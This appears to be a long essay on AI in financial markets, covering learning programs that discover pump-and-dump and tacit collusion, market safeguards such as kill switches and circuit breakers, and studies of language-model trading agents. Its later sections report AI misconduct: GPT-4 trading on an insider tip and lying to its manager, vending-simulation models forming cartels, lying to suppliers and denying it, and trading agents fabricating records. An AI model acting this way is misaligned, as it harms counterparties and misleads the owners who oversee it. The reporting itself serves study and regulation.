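*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests whether a program that chooses only how much to buy or sell at each step will find a pump-and-dump strategy, buying to push up a price and then selling at the inflated price. The strategy is possible in the simulated market because an order of size v moves the price in proportion to v^0.1, so large orders have little more effect than small ones. Selling twenty lots at once lowers the price by only 35 percent more than buying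 one lot raises it.

The program traded over 21 steps and had to finish with no holdings. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. This strategy made a small but statistically significant profit in the two calmer versions of the market. In the version with volatility based on Microsoft's shares, the program made no detectable profit, and neither did the best strategy the researchers could calculate with full knowledge of the market.

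The program discovered less than this result suggests. Its reward at each step favoured buying, even though a real buyer pays money out. When the researchers reversed the sign to match the cash a trader receives, the program sold first instead. In both versions, it only had to learn to keep pushing the price one way, because the rules then forced it to close its position, which completed the manipulation.

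Two other experiments are better examples of manipulation emerging from the pursuit of profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe one from 2020, in which Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps and varies its best-scoring strategies. The algorithm found a pump-and-dump pattern in an artificial market where some traders followed trends.

The other is recent work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on programs that can plan. As Goldstein explains, the basic Q-learning program only reacts to past results, whereas the planning version can anticipate the results of its actions. When an asset's value rose, several planning programs bought together and pushed the price well above the new value. Traders who follow price trends joined in, and the programs then sold to them as the price came back down. The planning programs did this without communicating, and the simpler ones didn't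 do it at all.

This experiment is some of the most direct support so far for the worry that greater capability makes profit-seeking more harmful, because the programs that could plan found a scheme that the simpler ones missed. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, calls planning the core technology behind agentic AI. But the designers chose a market with trend-followers to exploit and few enough speculators that they could coordinate. The experiment shows that planning programs can find such a scheme when one is available, but it shows much less about how often real markets offer one.

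### Laws that look for intent

Competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement. Goldstein says regulators have looked for communication or intent because they assumed people would struggle to collude without it. The simulated speculators never communicated, and their designers didn't instruct them to cooperate, so an investigator would find no messages or plan.

Aaron Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that this isn't collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou, Goldstein and Ji themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of the word, especially for programs that are merely over-cautious. But Dou, Goldstein and Ji define collusion by behaviour, and other investors get worse prices whatever we call it.

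Manipulation law has a similar difficulty. Honest market makers routinely cancel orders, so US futures law counts a cancelled order as spoofing only if the trader meant to cancel it when placing it. Prosecutors could show Navinder Sarao's intent, partly because he had his software modified for spoofing. If a program learns that posting and cancelling large orders raises its profit, there may be no person who intended it, and it isn't clear that the program has intentions in the legal sense.

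A law that punishes only what people knew or intended also gives owners a reason not to examine their best-scoring strategies. A firm that finds one resembling spoofing has to give it up or break the law knowingly, while a firm that never looks can keep the profit and say it didn't know.

Judging trades by their effects would remove that incentive, but it could punish innocent people. Waddell & Reed's sale in 2010 probably moved prices a lot, but nobody thinks it was manipulation. A compromise would be to hold owners responsible for failing to test what their systems have learned. Researchers have also proposed statistical audits that use only the data an algorithm generates in use, according to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. These would let a regulator check for collusion without having to prove intent.

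### What nobody has measured in real markets

None of these studies documents a trading system that taught itself to collude or manipulate prices in a live financial market. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen because, as Goldstein notes, outsiders have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

Market data can still expose collusion. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange rarely quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. These dealers were people, though, and the pattern was unusually easy to see.

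A regulator could check learning programs for the response in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation. After one firm trades unusually heavily, the others would briefly do the same, and then all of them would hold back again. Ordinary news can also make every firm trade heavily at once, so the regulator would need cases where one firm acted for a reason unrelated to the market, such as a technical fault. To tell whether the programs had learned the response by themselves, it would also need to see their rewards, training records and any instructions from staff.

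An exchange could also repeat the German petrol study if it knew when each market maker had switched to a learning system. If spreads widened only in the shares where all the main market makers had switched, collusion would be a likely explanation. If spreads narrowed as each firm switched, the learning systems would appear to be competing.

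## Can limits and stops set from outside contain a trading system?

A regulator who can't tell what a trading program has learned can still limit what it does. A rule that blocks every order above $10 million works equally well on a simple script and on a neural network that nobody can interpret. If rules like this are enough, understanding systems like Val and Flo matters much less.

Stock markets use several such controls, and an order meets them in roughly this sequence:

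| Control | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | The trading firm and its broker | An order that is too large, badly priced, or beyond a credit or capital limit | Positions held through other brokers |
| Kill switch | The firm, its broker or the exchange | A person's decision or an automatic condition, such as a maximum loss | What happens to half-finished trades |
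| Price band on one security | The exchanges | A price far from its recent average | Whether the new price or the average is the wrong one |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The exchanges | A large fall in a share index | Why the index fell, and trouble in single securities |
| Cancellation of trades | The exchanges, afterwards | A trade at a price far from normal | What the traders did next because of that trade |

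### Checks before an order leaves

Some US brokers once let clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them. The SEC ended this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. According to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, brokers must have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight Capital's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, which the SEC didn't accept.

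A limit on the size of each order isn't enough. Knight's router made more than 4 million trades totaling about 397 million shares, or roughly 100 shares per trade, so each one looked harmless. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it.

A limit on total positions can also fail, because each broker sees only the orders that pass through it. A fund with a $1 billion limit at each of four brokers can build a $4 billion position without breaching any of them. Archegos, an investment firm run by people, similarly spread its positions across several banks, which lost more than $10 billion when it collapsed in 2021.

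The European counterpart is Article 17 of the EU directive MiFID II, which has applied since 2018. It covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, while the US rule covers brokers with market access. More detailed EU rules require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages, as well as a way to cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. The UK has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. Both sets of rules also require firms to prevent their systems from contributing to a disorderly market, so a firm can be in breach even if its own trading made money.

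### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the box for the number of units. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to the order:

| Stage | Amount stopped or sold | Amount still live |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the order | | $444 billion |
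| Blocks that the trader can't override | $248 billion stopped | $196 billion |
| First checks in the algorithmic trading system | About $7 billion stopped | $189 billion |
| The system suspends 242 orders | $163 billion stopped | About $26 billion |
| The algorithm sells until the trader cancels | $1.4 billion sold | About $25 billion, then nothing |

Automatic controls stopped about 94 percent of the order by value. But Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK was down just over 4 percent within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

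The choice of algorithm probably limited the damage. The VWAP program was spreading the selling over the rest of the day when the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. An instruction to sell immediately could have sent far more to the market in that time, though nobody had designed the program as a safety control.

The controls that relied on people did badly. The trader received 711 warnings in one window that showed 18 at a time, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The trader overrode 646 of them without reading them, as the system allowed, and then clicked "OK" in the next window, which gave the total as about $196 billion.

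The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and its replacement didn't react to 284 alerts. A second team saw almost none of the alerts it should have seen because its software had filtered them out. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. While the order was running, Citigroup staff checked the newswires to find out why prices were falling.

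Citigroup already knew of a better control, because its New York desk had blocked baskets of shares above a set total value since 2013. The London desk had no such block. It had a limit of $2 billion on each share in a basket, which Citigroup cut to $250 million after the incident. Citigroup had also loosened a limit in the algorithmic system when markets became volatile early in the pandemic, and never reviewed whether the new level still worked. A firm loses something each time a limit interrupts legitimate trading, while the benefit of a tight limit may not appear for years, so limits will tend to rise over time unless somebody checks them.

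Several layers of control also help less when they fail together. If three controls each miss 10 percent of errors independently, all three miss one error in 1,000. Suppose instead that each control misses half of all errors on 2 percent of days, such as holidays when staff are away, and just over 9 percent on other days, so its average is still 10 percent. All three then miss about one error in 300.

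### How people got around a size limit

An earlier mistake at Citigroup shows that a limit can itself cause harm. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a holding from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned offsetting orders to buy and sell 3.5 million shares at the closing price. Both orders exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit on a single order, so the exchange rejected them.

The staff on duty saw only the rejected purchase. They split it into two smaller orders that the exchange would accept and sent the first, which was for 2 million shares with no price limit. They didn't notice the rejected sale until after the auction had closed. The purchase had pushed the price up. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

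Splitting the order was routine and broke no rule, since the exchange limited the size of each order but not the total a firm could buy. A learning program might get past a limit in the same way. The 2022 typing error was a much easier test of the controls, because an error doesn't adapt when a control blocks it.

The FCA and PRA fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million, well above what the 2022 error had cost it. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under the algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

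### Switching off one firm

A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones, but it doesn't close the positions the firm already has. Suppose a market maker has bought $50 million of shares and is halfway through selling futures to protect itself against a fall in their price. If somebody uses the kill switch then, the firm is left with $25 million of unprotected shares.

Staff therefore have a reason to hesitate, but hesitating can cost far more. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. At that rate, if an unnecessary stop costs $200,000, staff should stop the system before spending even one minute investigating whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 2 percent, which is long before they can be fairly sure there is one.

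An automatic trigger removes human hesitation from the decision to stop. WilmerHale notes that the SEC faulted Knight for having no control that would halt a system when it behaved abnormally. But automatic triggers can make many firms leave the market at the same time, as the safety checks on price data did in 2010.

### The five-second pause of 2010

In the flash crash, the exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds before the price recovered. The software does this when the next trades would move the price outside a set range, which can happen when one stop-loss order triggers another. People can't decide much in five seconds, but programs can compare prices and post new orders.

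Waddell & Reed's program sold fastest while the price was recovering, so the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return rather than by holding back the seller. A single recovery after a pause is limited evidence, though, and the labelling of delayed trades at about the same time may also have reassured buyers.

The pause applied only to the futures. Accenture's shares fell to one cent after the E-mini had already turned upwards, because nothing paused them.

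### More than a thousand halts in one day

The SEC responded by requiring pauses for individual securities. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, it approved a trial of single-stock circuit breakers in June 2010 and a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down in May 2012. The new mechanism prevents trades outside a band:

reference price × (1 ± b).

The reference price is roughly the average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, b is 5 percent. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes.

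The band catches sudden moves but can miss slow ones, because the average follows the price. A share that falls by 1 percent a minute stays only 2 or 3 percent below its recent average, so it could lose 45 percent in an hour without triggering a pause.

US shares opened sharply lower on August 24, 2015, largely because of worries about China's economy. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an SEC commissioner's figure of more than 1,000 halts in exchange-traded funds, about 85 percent of the total. These funds hold a basket of assets and trade like shares.

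Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of what it holds, but only if traders know what the shares inside the fund are worth and can trade them. That morning, many shares opened late or were halted. Traders couldn't value the funds reliably or protect themselves against losses, so many stayed away, and some funds traded far below the value of their assets.

The bands could then delay the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $100 a share, but panicked selling has pushed its price down to $70 and its reference price soon follows. With a band of 10 percent, which applied to many large securities just after the opening, nobody can pay more than $77. Buyers who push the price up to that level are correcting a mistake, but their buying triggers another halt, just as a new disturbance would. Each halt also makes it harder to value any other fund that holds the halted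 security.

According to The Trade, the SEC staff's study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges had been inconsistent about when and how they responded. The New York Stock Exchange's own paper, *Strengthening U.S. equity*, also concluded that the market's safeguards needed strengthening.

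This doesn't show that single-stock bands are worse than having no bands, because we can't observe how that morning would have gone without them. Each band worked as intended for its own security, but the trouble came from applying hundreds of them to securities whose prices depend on one another. Testing a band on one share at a time wouldn't have revealed this.

### When an approaching halt makes people hurry

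The next layer stops the whole US stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. On August 24, 2015, the index fell less than 7 percent, so the market-wide halt did not trigger, even though trading in individual securities stopped repeatedly.

Critics worry that investors will rush to sell before a halt locks them in. Suppose a fund needs cash today. Selling immediately costs it an extra c percent compared with selling gradually, but a halt before it finishes would cost h percent. If p is the probability of such a halt, the fund should hurry when

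p × h > c.

With c at 0.5 and h at 5, the fund should sell at once if p is above 10 percent. Its sales bring the index closer to the trigger, which raises p for everyone else and can lead the next fund to sell at once too.

China's experience fits this account. In January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies fell 5 percent, and closing the market for the day when the index fell 7 percent. Both triggers went off on the first day and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. On both days the index reached the second trigger within minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that week and said that some investors had sold early because of it.

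But Chinese shares had other reasons to fall, including the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. When the US breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, the index never reached the second trigger, and a later review for the US exchanges found no significant sign of a rush towards the first. The distance between triggers may explain part of the difference. After the first halt in China, investors knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. In the US, the next halt was 6 percentage points further down and would have lasted only 15 minutes.

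### Undoing trades

The last control is to cancel trades after the event. After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from the securities' prices at 2:40 p.m.

Canceling these trades rescued people who had sold a $40 share for a cent, but it could hurt traders who had helped to steady the market. Suppose a market maker bought 1,000 shares of a $40 company at $15 and sold them at $18. The exchange canceled the purchase because its price was more than 60 percent below $40, but let the sale stand because its price was only 55 percent below. The market maker then had to deliver 1,000 shares that it didn't have. If it bought them at $40, it lost $22,000 instead of earning $3,000. Some firms stopped trading during the crash partly because they feared this.

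Exchanges have also become stricter about cancelling trades. After Knight's failure in 2012, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, which left Knight with nearly all of its losses. There is a good case for being strict, because a firm that can count on cancellation has less reason to prevent errors. But it means that trades can be undone only if they were made at extreme prices, and only for a short time.

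### A stop for faulty AI

All of these controls react to something unusually large, such as an order, a loss or a price move. The simulated speculators that learned to collude traded less and moved prices less than competitors would have, so no size limit, price band or circuit breaker would have reacted to them. A system can therefore earn steady profits at other people's expense while staying within every limit in the market.

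Officials are now asking whether AI agents need further controls. In the June 2026 speech, Breeden said the Bank of England, the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank could explore guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". The three are using simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. They could also examine whether an agent's objective could include public goals, which would change the agent's target rather than contain its effects.

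An ordinary circuit breaker reacts to a fall in price whatever the cause. A stop that applied only to AI agents would require somebody to decide quickly that the agents were at fault and to identify their orders. European rules already require firms to record which algorithm was responsible for an order, which would help. But those records might not reveal an agent that only advised a person or passed its decision to an ordinary execution algorithm. Diagnosis can also be slow even inside a firm, as when Citigroup's staff couldn't immediately tell that their own firm was selling.

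Stopping only the AI agents might also make a fall in prices worse. Suppose investors want to sell 100 units and buy 90. If AI agents account for 40 of the sales and 70 of the purchases, stopping them leaves 60 units for sale and buyers for only 20, so the excess supply grows from 10 units to 40. Stopping all traders would avoid this, but that would be a market-wide circuit breaker with a different trigger.

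Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that, since a person can't approve every action, firms may need more sophisticated ways to assign responsibility. Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that she compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, and insisted that a human must be responsible for the models. Seers (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had said earlier that month that agents posed a distinct challenge to human oversight.

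Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". But by November the Bank's position was still mainly that safeguards should grow as agents gain authority. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee thought agents had so far seen limited use in systemically important functions, and that it recognised many agents could drain liquidity from a market even if each one pursued its intended objective.

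A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October somewhat supports the view that there is still time. Of the firms that answered in full, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2 percent had given any agent broad autonomy. But these are shares of firms, and a few large firms could affect a market far more than all the rest.

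### What the controls depend on

Market controls work as well as they do because of four features of trading:

- Orders reach an exchange through a small number of brokers and systems, which can block them.
- Shares and dollars are easy to count, so a limit can be a number.
- Exchanges can pause trading, and can sometimes cancel trades.
- Every order belongs to an identifiable firm that regulators can fine.

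Each of these is weaker for a general-purpose agent that does business outside a market:

| What the agent does | Can someone block it? | Can someone count it? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys things | Usually, at the bank or card network | Yes, though later obligations are harder to count | Often, through refunds |
| Hires people | At the payroll, but not when it makes the offer | Pay is countable, but what it asks them to do is not | Partly, after notice and at some cost |
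| Writes messages or code | Only if all its channels pass through one filter | The number, but not the effect | Rarely, once people have read or copied them |
| Negotiates | At the signature, but not before | No | Not the promises, threats or disclosures made on the way |

Outside a market, the closest equivalent to an order is a payment, and the closest to a pre-trade check is a spending limit. A $1,000 limit caps what an agent can spend, but the agent can still send a false statement to 10,000 customers for almost nothing, or promise a supplier something that costs its owner far more than $1,000 to deliver. A pause also does less outside a market. When an exchange halts a share, it stops everyone from trading it there, but an owner who pauses a negotiating agent doesn't stop the other side from acting on what the agent has already said.

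Liability for agents' purchases, even simple ones, is less settled than liability in markets. Breeden listed disputes over agents' mistaken or fraudulent transactions among the questions regulators and industry still have to answer. Business Quarter adds that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A stock exchange knows which member sent an order, but a shop that receives an order from an agent may know only that the payment went through.

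Some financial institutions have responded by restricting outside agents' access to their customers' accounts. This lets them block an agent, much as the market access rule lets brokers block their clients. It works only if the institution can recognise an agent, and an agent that logs in with its owner's password may look just like the owner.

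## How language-model agents behave when told to make money

The trading programs behind the older failures couldn't interpret what their owners meant, so we can't learn from those failures whether an agent that does understand will comply. Since 2025, people have told language models to make money by trading and by running shops, sometimes with real cash, and have published the results.

Some of the bad results come from incompetence, and others from competent pursuit of a target that leaves something out. As with Knight and the flash crash, we can tell them apart by asking whether the behaviour helped the agent's score. Buying thousands of useless gloves reduces profit, so it is a blunder. But an agent that invents a rival's quote to get a discount is pursuing its target well, because the lie increases profit, so the target needs attention.

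### Two fleets of trading agents

The longest public record comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes two fleets of large language model (LLM) agents that the researchers' own laboratory, DX Research Group, built and ran.

In the first fleet, copies of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, managed 3,505 accounts called vaults for 21 days from late February 2026. People had funded the vaults with real ether, a cryptocurrency. About every five minutes, each agent could do nothing or buy or sell from a list of 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people trade mostly as jokes or fads. Each trade cost 2.3 percent in fees, and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest coin.

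The second fleet began in June on Hyperliquid, a venue for perpetuals (futures contracts that never expire). Users created between 500 and 600 agents, of which about 100 were active at any time. Most agents traded a pretend balance of $10,000 at live prices, though a few users supplied real money. In both fleets, users set five sliders for traits such as risk tolerance and trading frequency, and could also describe a strategy in words.

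Neither fleet did well. In the first, 16 percent of vaults finished in profit, and the median vault ended with about half of its starting value. In the second, agents made money on 41 percent of completed trades over four days in August, compared with 50 percent for a sample of people on the same venue. Only 15 percent of the agents active that week were ahead, compared with 53 percent of the people. The human sample came from the venue's leaderboard, which may favour better traders. Fees don't explain the losses, because the agents would have lost about $148,000 by late July even without them.

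The people who ran the fleets also wrote the study, and outsiders can't check the raw records, which contain users' identities. They had little reason to invent results this poor, and they disclose that they have retracted three earlier findings. But they make the software that surrounds the model, so their conclusion that this software matters more than the model deserves some caution.

### 1,544 buyers in an hour

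Of the 3,454 active vaults, 1,544 bought the same coin, FEET, within one hour on March 1. Purchases peaked at 441 in a minute. When the researchers checked, 82 of the 908 vaults that bought the coin on its first day still held it, and most of those 82 were losing money.

The vaults' holdings also grew more alike over the three weeks. Of the coins held by at least one vault in a pair, the average share held by both rose from 30% to 47%. If each vault held five coins, the pair would have gone from sharing a little over two to a little over three.

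This looks like crowding, and it fits Hall's worry about many systems making the same trade. Copies of one model that read the same prices have almost no private information, so they can all make the same trade without following each other. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, language models followed the crowd less often than finance professionals did, but each trader there had a private hint to rely on.

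Herding was especially likely in this setting because there were only 12 coins and one model ran every vault. Even so, about 93 percent of trades fell in five-minute periods that included both buying and selling. The results are good evidence about what can happen when thousands of owners use the same agent, but much weaker evidence about agents from competing firms.

### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

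Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions from the second fleet into six equal groups by how volatile the market had been over the previous day. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although the market had been 5.7 times as volatile for the highest-volatility group as for the lowest.

At a leverage of 5, a move of about 20 percent against the agent wipes out its collateral. If hourly moves are independent, daily volatility was about 1.5 percent in the calmest group and 8.6 percent in the most volatile. A 20 percent move would therefore be about 13 times as large as a typical day's move in the calmest group, but only 2.3 times as large in the most volatile. To keep risk equal, an agent using a leverage of 5 in the calmest group would have had to cut it to just under 0.9 in the most volatile.

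The median result was a loss of 0.11 percent in the calmest group and 0.98 percent in the wildest. The venue liquidates, or forcibly closes, a position when losses have used up nearly all the collateral. It liquidated 0.7 percent of positions in the calmest group and 4.3 percent in the wildest. Real accounts would have fared worse, because the simulated accounts let losses run about twice as far before liquidation and ignored the effect of orders on prices.

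The operators had tried requiring agents to calculate and state, before opening a position, how far the price could move without triggering liquidation. Agents did so for only 45 percent of positions, and those positions were about the same size as the rest. The venue liquidated 5.8 percent of them, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. The researchers think agents tended to state the distance when they were about to trade aggressively, so stating it probably didn't cause the losses. Since the positions were no larger, the extra risk probably came from what the agents bought or how long they held it.

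Ignoring volatility was incompetence, because it made the agents poorer. But it is hard to spot by reading an agent's reasoning, because the agents to worry about in this fleet were the ones that had just worked out their liquidation distance, which made them sound careful.

### Sliders, instructions and a list of nine coins

Much of the risk came from settings that owners chose at the start. Moving the risk slider from lowest to highest raised leverage by about 1.7. Agents that chased recent price rises and had the highest frequency setting accounted for 11 percent of positions but 62 percent of liquidations. Agents with the same style but a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

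Barton and colleagues conclude that settings and software shaped behaviour more than anything in the strategy text, but their results are more mixed. When an owner specified leverage in words, the agent followed the instruction closely. Written instructions also routinely overrode the frequency slider in the second fleet, although the slider usually prevailed in the first. A safer conclusion is that designers decide, perhaps without noticing, whether an agent follows the slider or the text when the two conflict.

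The clearest effect came from a short list of assets that agents in the second fleet saw, although nobody meant it as an instruction. The list showed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. Agents chose 46.5 percent of their purchases and short sales from it, about five times as many as random choice would produce. The third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, attracted 1.75 times as many trades as the fourth, which wasn't. Assets on either side of that cut-off were otherwise much alike, so being on the list almost certainly caused the difference.

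A simple automatic exit would have helped more than any instruction the researchers tried. They calculated that closing each position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, which was not enough to make the fleet profitable. When the operators offered protective orders of this kind, a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without them over two days. Like the Knight Capital malfunction, this fault could have happened without a language model.

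### Agents that misreported their own trading

Both fleets produced false records. In the first, fabricated details appeared in 13 percent of trades at first and 6 percent three weeks later. They appeared in 41 to 54 percent of the turns when agents only observed the market.

Agents in the second fleet recorded income from funding payments, which holders of perpetual futures normally make to one another, but the simulated accounts never paid any. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later.

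None of this seems to have earned the agents anything, so there is little reason to call it deceit in pursuit of profit, but it still misleads the owner. Barton and colleagues now ignore what agents say about their profits and calculate the results from the trades.

### What live contests can measure

Three research groups have compared models by letting them trade pretend money at live prices. This avoids the leakage that spoils backtests of language models, but the contests are short.

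| Contest | Length | What the agents traded | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Market Arena | Two months in 2025 | Two shares and two cryptocurrencies, once a day | Four agent designs with five models each |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days in 2025 | 15 US shares and funds, and ten prediction markets | 21 models in one design |
| LiveMACE | About 30 days in 2026 | 17 US shares and six cryptocurrencies, every four hours | Five models in five designs |

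*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) concludes that agents in its Agent Market Arena consistently beat buying and holding an asset, but its results don't support "consistently". None of the 20 combinations of agent design and model beat holding Tesla shares, which rose 47 percent. Two beat holding bitcoin and five beat holding ether. Sixteen beat holding BioMarin shares, the only one of the four assets that fell in price. Any agent that sometimes sells or stays out of the market will tend to beat holding when the price falls.

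Their other main finding is better supported. The design of the agent, meaning the roles, memory and rules around the model, mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4.1 gained 41 percent on Tesla in one design and lost 39 percent in another. A third design produced exactly the same return with all five models, which suggests it left the model very little to decide.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested whether skill carries over from one market to another. All 21 models made money on shares, but 17 of them lost money on prediction markets, where people bet on events. GPT-4.1 came first in shares with a gain of 6 percent, but lost 34 percent on prediction markets. A model's rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard had almost no relationship with its return on shares, and higher-ranked models tended to have somewhat worse returns on prediction markets.

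Luck could account for much of this. Fifty trading days is about a fifth of a year. Over that period, the earlier formula for the luckiest of many unskilled strategies gives an expected Sharpe ratio of about 4.3 for the best of 21 independent portfolios. The best share portfolio had a ratio of 2.6. The portfolios overlapped, so luck would produce a lower figure than 4.3, but the ranking is still very weak evidence of which model trades best.

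Yu and colleagues argue that the agents weren't guessing, because they would have done worse if they had acted on out-of-date decisions. In prediction markets, a delay would have lowered performance by about 2 percentage points. In shares, a two-day delay would have made almost no difference, which suggests the agents had little skill at timing.

The two-fleet study measured luck more directly. Two set-ups that were identical except for a 15-minute difference in their schedules had different results: one lost $88 and the other gained $21. Other pairs diverged by similar amounts. The researchers also gave three leading models the same 416 recorded situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, though one model cost 25 times as much to run as another.

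Public contests have the same weakness. The best known, Alpha Arena, gave each of six models $10,000 of real money in 2025. Barton and colleagues credit it with making the field popular, but point out that it publishes profits without the records that would explain them.

### Rule-breaking through bad arithmetic

A contest can measure how well agents follow rules more reliably than it can measure profit, because each agent makes many decisions under the same rules. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a ranked set of trading rules, including a maximum leverage of 5 and a cap on holdings in one asset. The agents had to say which rules they had checked, and a program then checked the trades.

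Agents passed between 61 percent (Qwen3-Max) and 89 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the checks on the strictest rules. Profit did not predict how many they passed. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both made about 5.7 percent, but GPT-5.4 passed 68 percent of the checks and DeepSeek passed 88 percent. Profit rankings also changed much more during the month than rankings for rule-following.

Many of the breaches came from miscalculation rather than knowingly breaking the rule for profit. An agent would mention the cap on a single asset, then make a mistake when adding up its current holdings, the planned purchase and the price change. A pre-trade limit like those brokers use would easily catch these errors. By contrast, many of DeepSeek's permitted trades came with little sign that it had checked the rules, and some were based on a mistaken belief about what it owned. An owner who looked only at the trades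 would have thought DeepSeek was more careful than it was.

### Who lets agents trade

The Bank of England's survey found that professional firms are still cautious. The traders in St. Clair's article expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the value of human relationships.

Some retail investors have moved faster. The owners of the 3,505 vaults risked their own ether, and the broker Robinhood now offers AI agents to ordinary investors. A sceptical article from Advisor Perspectives, *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026), notes that most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or underperform. If many customers of one broker rely on the same model, they could resemble the first DX fleet, although they would choose from thousands of shares instead of 12 coins.

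### The insider-trading test and what followed

The trading agents above mostly failed to make money, but an earlier experiment, in 2023, had raised the concern that an agent might succeed by cheating. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 trade for an imaginary firm that badly needed better results. The model received a tip about a coming merger and had been told that its managers would not approve of using such information. It often traded on the tip anyway and gave a manager a false reason for the trade.

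Nobody had told the model to cheat or lie. But the designers had put it under strong pressure with one obvious temptation, so the test showed that a model could behave this way but gave little evidence of how often one would. The model is also long out of date. In later tests, agents run a whole business and have many chances to cheat, without being steered towards any particular one.

The best-known test is Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The model's score is the amount of money it has at the end, averaged over five runs, so lying to a supplier doesn't lower the score unless the supplier reacts to it. In another version, the Arena, several models run competing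 machines at the same location.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Even the top models earn only a small fraction of that, according to Epoch AI.

### Cartels and invented quotes

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, provided an early example of serious misconduct in these tests. It recruited three rival models into a cartel that charged $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. It also falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought from no one else, and got a 40 percent discount, Claude World reports. The news site Futurism adds that it steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

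Unlike the gloves or the fixed leverage, a 40 percent discount raises the score. This was a competent way to pursue the target, but most owners of a real business would reject it, or at least not want it to come out in court.

Later models varied a good deal:

| Model | Conduct | Commercial result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds | Lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
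| GPT-5.5 | Clean tactics against Opus 4.7 | Beat Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models | Earned less than its predecessor |
| Claude Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation | Underperformed |

Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had an obvious interest in the result, though Andon Labs ran the test.

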